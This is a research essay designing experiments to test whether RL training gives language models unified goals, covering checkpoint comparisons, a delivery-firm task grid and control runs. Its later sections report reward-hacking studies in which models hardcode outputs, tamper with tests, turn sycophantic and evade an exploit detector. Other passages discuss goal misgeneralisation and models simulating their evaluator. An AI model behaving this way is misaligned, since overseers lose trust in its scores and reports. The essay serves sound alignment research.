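The reasoning set had a narrow effect. Removing it made almost no difference on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, or on ARC-Challenge. It also made no difference on a set of logical-deduction puzzles, even though the latents fire while the model works on them. This weakens any argument from overlap, because a researcher who looked only at activity would have listed these latents as shared between arithmetic and logic, even though the model didn't need them for the logic puzzles.

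Adding the reasoning set's directions to the original model did not reproduce the effect of RL, and holding the set's latents at a chosen level gained at most 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. The latents stay active throughout a solution in the RL model but fade in the original model. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain, which a fixed intervention can't replace. Attempts to insert a goal into a model will probably face the same difficulty, and the latents may still matter even if the insertion fails.

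### What is still open about goals

Shi and colleagues' shared latents could belong to a goal, a skill or a format, because on all seven tests these would operate together and lead to the same choice. Using a single training run makes them even harder to separate. The run changed one set of weights to meet one reward, and every test measured the effects of that same change, so some shared latents were to be expected.

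Du and colleagues found shared surface-level changes and a skill limited to arithmetic, but no sign of a goal. Their method would have missed a goal in at least two situations. First, the goal could lie in the variation in activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained, which is slightly more than half of the total. Second, the goal could have existed before RL. An instruction-tuned model may already be trying to give the user a correct answer, and rewarding correct answers would not push it to change that goal. A checkpoint diff detects only changes, so it would show new formatting but not the goal that the formatting served. Du and colleagues also announce a synthetic benchmark, with target features known by construction, to test whether RL can create new features. They report no results from it, so it is also unknown whether their method would detect a newly created goal.

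Du and colleagues report the most suggestive observation about goals as a side result in their appendix. In one long run on an enlarged set of MATH problems, the average answer to a training prompt shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to write only the answer in its tags. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length on GSM8K and MATH-500. A goal reductionist would see a habit triggered by familiar prompts. A goal realist could reply that a model with the single goal of getting its answer accepted would behave the same way if it had memorized the training answers and had to work out the others. One could test these explanations by changing a number in each familiar problem so that the memorized answer is wrong. A triggered habit should still produce the old answer, while a model with the goal of getting its answer accepted should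 go back to working the problem out if it detects the change.

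## Which tasks should the suite contain?

Shi and colleagues tested their models on several subjects, but every test used multiple-choice questions, so the overlap they found may have come from the format. Adding subjects might not fix this, because tasks on different subjects can still share nearly everything else. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) presents GURU, a collection of 92,000 RL problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and tables. In four of the six, a program checks a final answer that the model puts in a marked place, such as a box or a pair of tags, and the reward in all six is either 1 or 0. A latent for putting the answer in the marked place could therefore grow stronger in four domains and be mistaken for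 a unified goal.

The domains also differ in unintended ways, such as their effect on answer length. When Cheng and colleagues trained a separate model on each domain, answers grew longer in mathematics and science and shorter in code, logic and tables. If the code and logic models shared latents, the reason might be a common way of reasoning, or just that both had learned to write shorter answers.

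A suite for this experiment therefore has to vary at least four factors separately:

- the rewarded outcome, meaning the state of affairs that earns the reward
- the surface format, meaning how the prompt looks and what form the answer must take
- the skill needed to bring the outcome about
- the length of the episode, from a single answer to dozens of turns with feedback in between

### A grid of eight tasks

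Crossing all four factors, with two settings each, gives 16 tasks. The proposed grid below uses eight of them. In every episode, the model makes a decision for a town council that affects two delivery firms, one smaller than the other. In the arithmetic tasks, it chooses between contracts with different prices and costs. In the route tasks, it chooses which streets to close for repairs, which blocks some deliveries. A simulator then calculates each firm's earnings. In tasks 1 to 4, the reward is the smaller firm's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned. Tasks 5 to 8 use the same formula for the larger firm.

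| Task | Rewarded outcome | Format | Skill | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smaller firm earns more | Prose, boxed answer | Arithmetic | 1 decision |
| 2 | Smaller firm earns more | Prose, boxed answer | Arithmetic | 20 decisions |
| 3 | Smaller firm earns more | Data table, coded command | Routes | 1 decision |
| 4 | Smaller firm earns more | Data table, coded command | Routes | 20 decisions |
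| 5 | Larger firm earns more | Prose, boxed answer | Arithmetic | 1 decision |
| 6 | Larger firm earns more | Prose, boxed answer | Routes | 1 decision |
| 7 | Larger firm earns more | Data table, coded command | Arithmetic | 20 decisions |
| 8 | Larger firm earns more | Data table, coded command | Routes | 20 decisions |

The prompt never states which firm to favour, so the model has to learn this from the reward. If the prompt did state it, the model could follow the prompt without learning a goal through RL. (A run that trains on both outcomes at once would need some cue to show which one applies, such as the name of the council department.) The firms get new names in every episode so that a latent for one particular name can't be mistaken for a goal. The best option for one firm should rarely be the best for the other, because otherwise the two rewards would reinforce the same behaviour.

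Eight tasks make 28 pairs. Half of them are especially useful:

| What the two tasks have in common | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the rewarded outcome | 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 5 and 8, 6 and 7 |
| Everything except the rewarded outcome | 1 and 5, 4 and 8 |
| Only the format | 2 and 6, 3 and 7 |
| Only the skill | 1 and 7, 4 and 6 |
| Only the length | 2 and 8, 3 and 5 |
| None of the four | 1 and 8, 4 and 5 |

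Suppose a researcher trains one copy of the model on each task and compares which latents changed. Tasks 1 and 8 share none of the four factors, so their overlap is the baseline for any two runs in the suite. If tasks 1 and 4 overlap more than that, the extra overlap can't come from format, skill or length. If tasks 1 and 7 overlap as much as tasks 1 and 4, sharing arithmetic has the same effect as sharing an outcome, and the case for a unified goal is weaker.

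The pairs that differ only in the rewarded outcome allow a sharper comparison. Let $\Delta_t(k)$ be the change in latent $k$'s average activation during RL on task $t$, and compute two differences:

$$D_1(k) = \Delta_1(k) - \Delta_5(k), \qquad D_2(k) = \Delta_4(k) - \Delta_8(k)$$

Tasks 1 and 5 use identical prompts, so the researcher can measure both changes on the same text. In an invented example, a latent for adding up prices rises by 0.40 in tasks 1 and 5 and does not change in tasks 4 and 8, so the difference within each pair is zero. Another latent changes by +0.30 in task 1 and −0.10 in task 5, a difference of 0.40, and by +0.25 in task 4 and −0.05 in task 8, a difference of 0.30. The second latent's change depends on which outcome is rewarded in both pairs, even though the pairs differ in format, skill and length. That makes it a candidate for part of a unified goal, though it might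 only represent attention to small firms.

Comparing pairs of tasks in the grid cannot reveal a goal that serves the model equally well on all eight, such as "get a high score from the simulator", because it would add to the overlap of every pair, including tasks 1 and 8. Eight tasks also separate the factors imperfectly. The outcome is balanced against the other three factors, but six of the eight tasks pair either prose with arithmetic or coded commands with routes. Estimates of the effect of format will therefore be less precise, and a researcher who cares about that effect should use all 16 tasks.

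The tasks also need to start at similar difficulty, and changing a task's format can change how hard it is. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. RL produced no meaningful improvement when they showed the board as a matrix, so they listed the coordinates of the walls and the box instead. A checkpoint diff from the matrix version would have measured little successful learning. One remedy is to use problem generators like those in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which move up a level whenever the model solves 90% of the hardest problems it currently gets. The same rule could set the number of contracts or streets in the delivery world.

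### When a shortcut earns the same reward

If the prompts in tasks 1 to 4 always mentioned the smaller firm second, a model could earn full reward by favouring whichever firm came second, without representing size at all. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this kind of failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

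Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new environment, the agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one that trained it. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs a test in which the intended goal and the shortcut lead to different actions, and must be able to recognise competent pursuit of either. Even then, several shortcuts may fit the agent's behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have learned "go right" or "go to the wall at the end", and additional experiments were needed to favour "go right".

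In the original CoinRun experiment, placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. An experimenter who wants to know what ambiguous training produces must therefore keep every conflicting episode out of the training set, since even a few could change the result. A second model, trained with 2% of such episodes included, would be a useful comparison because the two models would have nearly the same training but perhaps different goals.

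CoinRun is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain goal misgeneralisation. Later work has asked which goal an agent will pick up. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small image-reading agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned one goal and then another. Each agent then faced mazes containing two objects, in all 276 combinations, some with a colour or shape that it had never seen. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the agent's choice between objects $A$ and $B$ as

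$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Scores fitted on three quarters of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs of objects.

Training did not require such consistent preferences, so a goal realist may find them encouraging, but heuristics could produce them too. An agent attracted separately to crosses and to red things would rank objects consistently by adding the two attractions. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, and reversing the order of two goals with a common feature could change the final preferences a lot. A suite that trains on tasks one after another therefore has to vary their order.

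General principles don't reliably predict which shortcut a network will take. In one of the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. All these agents are small networks that learned from scratch, whereas a language model starts a task with many more associations.

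The delivery tasks need a version in which the shortcut of favoring the firm mentioned second fails. The smaller firm comes second in every training prompt and first in every test prompt. The researcher counts how often the model makes the best choice for the smaller firm, the best choice for the firm mentioned second, or a choice that is good for neither, and treats only the third as a failure of capability.

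A flawed grader provides another such test, and it covers what the grid misses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that fits several goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. It applies this result to show that a model may learn to simulate the process that evaluates it instead of being honest, even if the evaluations are always correct during training. To look for this, the experimenter could mention in some test prompts that the simulator wrongly counts cancelled contracts as income. A model that aims at the score then has a reason to cancel contracts, while a model that aims at the smaller firm's earnings does not.

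### Disturbances that should and shouldn't matter

Arghal and colleagues' grid mazes, where GPT-OSS-20B collected a useless key, show how to build such tests for a language model. The researchers did no RL themselves, so their results describe a finished model. They first reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it, or swapped its start and goal. These changes keep the shortest route the same length, so they should make no difference, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance. The equivalent for the delivery tasks would be to mirror the street map or reorder the contracts. If a model's preference for the smaller firm disappears when the contracts change places, the model never had a general preference for smaller firms.

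They then added a lure to one set of mazes by placing a useless key on one of two equally short paths to the goal. Each maze had a twin without the key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without, but with only 100 pairs of runs, a gap of four points could easily be chance. The suite should include similar twins, because they help to separate the effect of the key from the effect of the maze's shape. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the key attracts the model because keys mean progress in games, an association it would have learned long before the experiment. The delivery tasks could have a similar problem, since a base model may already be biased for or against small businesses. Half the training runs should therefore reward one firm and half the other, as they do in the grid.

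### Opposite outcomes

Tasks 1 and 5 reward different outcomes but not opposite ones, since both reward the model when some firm does well. A ninth task would reuse the prompts of task 1 but reward the model for keeping the smaller firm's earnings as low as possible. The model would have to identify the same firm and do the same calculations, then choose the option with the lowest earnings instead of the highest. A latent that directs attention to the smaller firm should strengthen in both runs, while one that represents the firm's success as the target should strengthen only in task 1, or move in opposite directions in the two runs. A tenth task could reverse the reward in task 4 in the same way, to check that any latent found this way also works with routes and coded commands.

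### Held-out tasks

The eight combinations missing from the grid are natural tests. For example, no training task rewards the smaller firm for a single decision about routes written in prose. If RL on the other tasks taught a preference for the smaller firm, the model should show it here without further training. However, these tests only recombine elements the model has already seen in training. Zeng and colleagues held out 50 of their 400 problem types for testing, which is a serious test of skill, but the new problems still have a single correct output that a program can check. Brown and Young went further by including a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

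The delivery suite should have at least one held-out task with a new setting for each factor, such as a phone conversation instead of a written prompt, or a decision that depends on reading a regulation closely. One task should leave out delivery firms and have the model divide a budget between a small school and a large one. If the model's preference carries over to schools, that would suggest a broad goal, such as "help the smaller party". If it doesn't, the model could still have a unified goal about delivery firms, so the researchers have to say beforehand how broad a goal they are looking for.

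### Measuring transfer before looking inside

All of these tests can begin without a sparse dictionary. The researcher trains on task $i$, tests on task $j$, and records the change in score:

$$T_{ij} = s_j(\text{after RL on } i) - s_j(\text{base model})$$

This takes far less compute than training dictionaries, and it shows whether there is a common effect for latents to explain. In the delivery grid, the most informative number is $T_{14} - T_{18}$, because tasks 4 and 8 have identical prompts but reward different firms. If RL on task 1 only made the model better at reading and planning, both scores should rise about equally. If it taught a preference for the smaller firm, the score on task 4 should rise relative to task 8. If the two scores stay equal, latents shared between tasks 1 and 4 are unlikely to represent a goal that guides behaviour. However, the scores could also stay equal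 because the model is too weak at routes to act on any preference, so the researcher also needs to check that its choices on task 4 beat random ones.

Results from ordinary agent environments show why we can infer little about goals from a raw transfer score. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on one of five environments at a time and tested them on all five. Training on the shopping simulator WebShop raised the 3B model's score there by 73 percentage points, but its average score on the other four environments by only 6. The 7B model's score on BabyAI, a grid world, rose by about 6 to 13 points after training on any one of the other environments. Almost any practice at acting in turns seems to improve BabyAI scores, so a gain there is weak evidence that BabyAI has something special in common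 with the training task.

Transfer can also help in only one direction. Training the 7B model on WebShop improved its BabyAI score from 67% to 79%, while training it on BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 29% to 10%. The usual measures of overlap between two sets of latents give the same number in both directions, so they can't reproduce this pattern.

Liu, Guan and colleagues found that transfer among four environments depended mostly on how much information the model had to process at each step and how much planning the task required, and much less on similarity of subject. Training on Sokoban improved performance in a simulated science laboratory more than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look much more like the laboratory. Adding irrelevant details to the training prompts also improved transfer. These results suggest that transfer comes from shared skills such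 as filtering information, so the delivery prompts should contain the same amount of irrelevant detail in every task.

### Does cheating spread?

The best behavioural evidence for something like a common goal comes from reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, studied three forms of it in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), length bias (padding answers) and code gaming (passing visible tests by hardcoding the outputs or tampering with the tests). They trained a "Hacker" model to get high scores from a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) while evading an exploit detector.

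Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing had rewarded it for sycophancy. Training only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on all three raised the two rates to 68.9% and 59.7%. Agreeing with a user and tampering with a test have little in common in format or required skills, so these two tasks come close to sharing only the rewarded outcome, which is the grader's approval.

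A single goal of pleasing the grader would explain the result, but so would a looser habit of taking shortcuts, or a cheating persona like the one Wang and colleagues found. The reported comparison is with the model before RL, but a model trained on code with tests it couldn't cheat would be a better comparison, because RL on code might make a model give in to users more easily for reasons unrelated to cheating. The Hacker's tasks also had a second thing in common, a reward for evading detection in every domain.

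Beigi and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one exploit recognises the others. Detection transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length bias, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Transfer to or from code gaming scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Yet cheating spread most to other domains when the model was trained on code gaming. Behaviour can apparently spread between tasks whose internal signatures look different, although the detector used activations from the reward model rather than from the model that was cheating. A checkpoint diff of the Hackers themselves would show whether the same latents changed.

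### Comparing transfer with internal changes

*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind using π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers trained ten copies of π0.5 with RL, each on a different task from the suite LIBERO-Spatial. Most of the benefit of RL came from a small component that adjusts the network at each step of generating a movement. For each copy, the researchers recorded how RL had changed one output of that component, the shift vector, and measured how closely the changes for different tasks aligned. They also tested every copy on every task and checked, for each task, whether the tasks with the most similar internal changes to it also had the most similar patterns of transfer.

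The ten rank correlations averaged 0.504 and ranged from 0.224 to 0.794, the value cited in the paper's introduction. Each is based on only nine other tasks, and with so few points a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant on its own. The ten tasks also come from one suite, so similar interfaces or movements could explain the correlations.

Two features of the method would need to change before it could provide evidence about goals. The shift vector depends only on the step in the generation process, not on the image or the instruction, so it can't represent a target that changes from one instruction to the next. Oh and colleagues also treated vectors pointing in opposite directions as similar, which is reasonable for finding related tasks but would hide the difference between helping the smaller firm and harming it. Otherwise, the delivery suite could follow the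 same procedure, measuring transfer first and predicting in writing which pairs will have the most similar internal changes.

### What existing suites offer

Using one of the several large suites that already exist for RL on language models would save a great deal of work. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides over 100 problem generators with separate settings for difficulty, structure and style. The style settings change features such as variable names and framing without making a problem harder, which is close to varying format alone. But every generator rewards a correct answer, and training adds a 0.2 bonus for proper formatting to the 1.0 reward for correctness. In the paper's tests, a model trained on games gained 21.8 points on algebra. Better formatting may account for part of that gain, even though the reported accuracy excludes the bonus.

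*GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) offers tasks ranging from a single answer to more than 100 turns. Its software can modify an existing task, for instance by giving the model a search tool or changing how much of the history it sees. This varies the task's length while keeping the question the same, though a new tool also requires a new skill. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 synthetic environments in which a model uses tools to change a database. Because the grader can inspect the database, an experimenter could in principle reward a different final state without changing the interface.

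*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a factorial design. It builds each environment in three layers: the rules and reward, the information the model receives, and a "skin" that presents this information as text or images. One set of rules can have several skins. Eight of its 36 published environments use misleading wording, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. This separates models that have learned the rules from those that rely on word associations. Generating an environment costs $4.12 on average.

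| Suite | What it varies | What it leaves fixed or tied together |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Skill, difficulty, some wording | Correct answers always earn the reward; one turn; same formatting bonus |
| GURU | Subject and skill | Grader depends on subject; answer length drifts with subject |
| RLVE's 400 environments | Skill and difficulty | Always one checkable output |
| Xi and colleagues' five environments | Reward frequency, strictness about valid actions, knowledge needed, 5 to 30 turns | Each environment is a fixed bundle, so many factors change at once |
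| GEM | Length, tools, visible history | New tools bring new skills |
| Agent World Model | Everyday scenario and tools | Always tool use over several turns |
| AutoEnv | Rules, visible information, appearance | Reward and rules sit in the same layer |

None of these suites was designed to compare otherwise identical tasks that reward different outcomes, which is the most important comparison here. Their builders wanted models to succeed at more tasks, so they didn't need to vary what counts as success. AutoEnv would need the smallest change, which is to move the reward function into a separate layer so that the experimenter can replace it without changing the rules. Zhang and colleagues have so far used their environments to test methods that rewrite an agent's prompts or code, so a pilot would also need to show that RL on a model's weights works in them.

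## Which checkpoints should be compared, and which control runs are needed?

A researcher could train eight copies of a model, one on each delivery task, or train a single copy on all eight in a joint run. If RL strengthens the same latents in all the separate copies, then separate agents have converged, perhaps because the base model had those latents ready to use. This doesn't show that any one agent carries a goal from task to task, since each copy was trained on only one. A joint run tests directly whether an agent does this. Wentworth's argument that training favours compact solutions also applies mainly to joint runs, because only a joint run requires one network to store solutions to several tasks.

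*Audio-R1* (2026) compares the two designs for an audio model, using changes in weights. The updates from single-task runs pointed in largely unrelated directions, while the update from the joint run was closer to each of them. This may look like unification, but simple addition would produce it too. Suppose the $n$ single-task updates $\Delta_i$ have equal length and lie at right angles to each other, and the joint run just adds them up. Then

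$$\cos(\Delta_{\text{joint}}, \Delta_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With four tasks, the joint update would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each single-task update, while any two single-task updates would have a similarity of 0.

A merged model would help to show whether joint training unified what the model learned from each task or only added it together. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) also finds that RL updates for different reasoning tasks are roughly at right angles, and proposes training each task separately and then merging the updates. The merged model contains what the separate runs learned, but no training step rewarded it for handling the tasks together. Latents that the joint model uses across tasks and the merged model doesn't would be better candidates for a unified goal. But the merge may fail. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two 7B models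 trained by RL on mathematics were merged, every standard method tried produced a model that did worse on GSM8K than the average of the two originals. The researcher should therefore check that the merged model still works before comparing latents.

For the delivery tasks, a good design would train one copy on tasks 1 and 4 and another on tasks 5 and 8. Both copies get the same two kinds of prompt, but each is rewarded for a different firm's success. A joint run on all eight tasks needs a cue to show which firm to favour, so it is a better test for a planner that takes its target from the prompt than for one standing goal. Joint training need not reduce performance. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of all six GURU domains did as well as or better than models trained on one domain.

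As in Shi and colleagues' experiment, some overlap is inevitable in joint runs because every task uses the same changed weights. To allow for this, the researcher can also give task 4's prompts to the copy trained only on task 1. If the same latents become more active there too, joint training did not spread them.

Leave-one-out runs train on every task but one and then test on the missing task. If ablating the shared latents changes the model's choices on a task it never trained on, the latents can't be a by-product of training on that task. Task 3 differs from task 4 only in length, so a model trained on task 3 will find task 4 easy, and a serious test would leave out both. A higher score on the missing task is not enough to show a unified goal. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on other domains improved performance a good deal in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining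 data, but only a little in logic, simulation and tables. Familiarity with the subject could explain that pattern without any goal.

### Matching checkpoints

The researcher also has to decide which checkpoints to compare across runs. One could match them by training steps, reward gained, or distance from the base model, but checkpoints matched by any one of these rules will still differ in other ways.

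Equal steps can mean unequal amounts of learning. Many of the studies in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares the model's attempts at the same question. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out how strongly GRPO pushes a model towards some feature of its answers, such as a particular shortcut. Say that $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and that the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, the push is proportional to

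$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If all attempts at a question succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from it. With eight attempts, the square root of successes times failures is 4 when half succeed but only about 2.6 when one does. After equal numbers of steps, a task that the model rarely solves may therefore show fewer changed latents simply because it provided less training.

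Matching checkpoints by reward gained corrects for this, but not for differences in how each run earned it. One run may have gained its first 20 points by learning where to put the answer, and another by learning to plan routes.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which the trained model finds the base model's outputs less probable than the base model does:

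$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(o \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}\right]$$

Two models can be equally far from the base model in different directions. The measured distance also depends on episode length, because an episode of 20 decisions has more tokens over which differences add up than a shorter one. The researcher should therefore divide by the number of tokens, although this dilutes a change that affects only the few tokens that state a decision.

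*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that KL divergence on the new task determines how much a model forgets of its other abilities. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting in that paper's experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across its own models, methods and datasets, or 27% of the variance, though it estimated each divergence from just 100 examples. Checkpoints matched by KL divergence may therefore still differ greatly in what training did to the rest of the model. *RL's Razor* also found that RL tends towards the solutions to a new task that are closest to the base model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up much further away. An RL checkpoint and a supervised checkpoint will therefore rarely match in both score and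 distance from the base model.

A reasonable compromise, proposed here, is to compare the checkpoints at which each run has made 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its final gain in reward, report the steps and KL divergence for each, and check whether the conclusion holds when checkpoints are matched by steps or KL divergence instead. Comparing only one pair of checkpoints would be risky because different changes happen at different times. Du and colleagues found that most of the formatting changes came within 50 steps, while Abdulsalam and colleagues saw the most interesting strategies appear thousands of steps into training. Some early changes also disappear. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025) found that about 8.5% of the weights that changed at some point during one run were back at their starting values by the end.

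### The control runs

A control run differs from the RL run in only one factor. The controls below are a proposal for the delivery tasks, though most have precedents.

| Control | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different random seed | How much two runs differ by chance when everything they could learn is the same | Why the shared latents are shared |
| Rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts, with the same grader | Changes from practising successful answers | A goal, since the grader still selects the answers |
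| Random reward | Changes that the training procedure causes whatever earns the reward | Layout and skills that only an informative reward would teach |
| Reward for format only | Learning to give the answer in the required form | Skills and goals |
| Benign twin of the same data | Subject matter and skills | Anything that differs between the twins besides the goal |
| Same text through both models | Latents that fire differently only because the models write different things | Which changes in weights led the model to write differently |

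A benign twin keeps as much of the training data as possible but removes the thing under investigation. For a model that learned to write insecure code, the twin would train on secure answers to the same requests. For task 1, each of the twin's prompts could include an extra line naming a randomly chosen firm to favour. The twin would learn the same arithmetic and format and would have to pay attention to both firms, but would have no reason to develop a standing preference for the smaller one. It would also learn to obey the extra line. To balance the prompts, the original run should include a line of similar length that has no effect on the reward.

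### Random rewards are not a neutral control

One might expect a model trained on coin tosses to learn nothing, so that any latents it shares with a properly trained model would be noise. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this can be badly wrong. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 after random and correct rewards, which the first section mentioned, come from their study. The model started at 49.4%, and the gains in percentage points were:

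| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before RL, it did this in 65% of solutions, although it could not run the code, and it was more accurate when it did. Random rewards raised the share to 95.6%. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random or incorrect rewards usually did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

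Shao and colleagues attribute the way random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards raise each token's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping limits these changes unevenly, so the net effect is to shift the model towards what it already tended to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, which drifted up or down by chance in separate runs.

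Later work disputes how much this explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* favours contamination as the explanation, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that only correct rewards gave stable gains on the former paper's clean benchmark. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that greater predictability alone doesn't improve its scores. They propose a different explanation of how misaligned rewards can help, even without contamination. According to *Checking the Checkers*, they also consider the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal and report gains outside the Qwen family. The studies differ in prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause is unsettled.

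The result matters for the experiment on goals whichever explanation is right. Suppose RL on mathematics and RL on programming both make a Qwen model write more Python. The latents for Python would then appear in both checkpoint diffs, and might do so even if both rewards were random. A random-reward run on each task would expose this overlap. It would also have been a valuable check for Shi and colleagues, whose two models were both from the Qwen family. They treated questions that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards as evidence of generalisation, whereas *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats such questions as leaked from the model's training data. If the same latents also became more active on those questions after training with random rewards, the information in the reward would explain little of the increase.

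The timing of the comparison also matters. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code first rose sharply, as it did with spurious rewards, then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. Correct and spurious rewards would therefore look more alike at an early checkpoint than at a late one.

A graded version of the control would corrupt only part of the reward. A latent that represents the smaller firm's success should strengthen less as the reward tracks that success less closely, while a habit that the algorithm amplifies might strengthen just as much. Two studies suggest that the results will depend on the model and task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels, but that Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, deteriorated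 at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, although a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 8.6 percentage points of the clean run on MATH-500. Noise also made the model's answers shorter, so the researcher should compare latents on texts of equal length.

These are reasons to run the experiment on at least two families of models. A family on which random rewards have little effect would give the cleaner test.

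### RL against rejection fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is the most common control for RL, but it often changes both the type of training and the source of the training text. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the supervised copy imitated a larger model's solutions, while the RL copy learned from its own attempts. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which a model imitates its own successful attempts, is the better control because the text comes from the model itself, as in RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the source of the text can matter more than the type of training. Supervised fine-tuning on outside text left only about 7% of a Llama 8B model's weights unchanged, while RFT left 91% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged, as many as a typical RL run.

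Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the most careful comparison of RL and RFT so far. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with fixed rules for replacing a symbol with a string of others, or the string with the symbol. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would exceed this limit, so the model has to combine several steps into one. RL and RFT used the same prompts, reward for the final symbol, and number of attempts per problem. The only difference was that RL also learned from failed attempts.

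RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off, while RL kept improving and overtook it. RL's lead was largest on the hardest problems. Because the rules are known, the researchers could check every step. RL first got better at single steps. Its valid combined steps began to increase after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. RFT also tried many combined steps, but most were invalid.

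For example, suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. For GRPO, the expression in brackets in the formula above is 2/4 − 3/4 = −0.25, so RL discourages the shortcut. RFT discards the failures and trains on the four successes, half of which contain the shortcut, so the model learns to copy it.

A latent that strengthens under RL but not under RFT therefore probably depends on the contrast between success and failure. A latent that strengthens under both may still be related to a goal, because the grader chooses which attempts RFT imitates, and a model could acquire the same goal that way. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that, for very small updates and unlimited samples, RFT and RL push the model in the same direction. Early checkpoints of the two runs should therefore look similar, and comparing them becomes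 informative only later in training.

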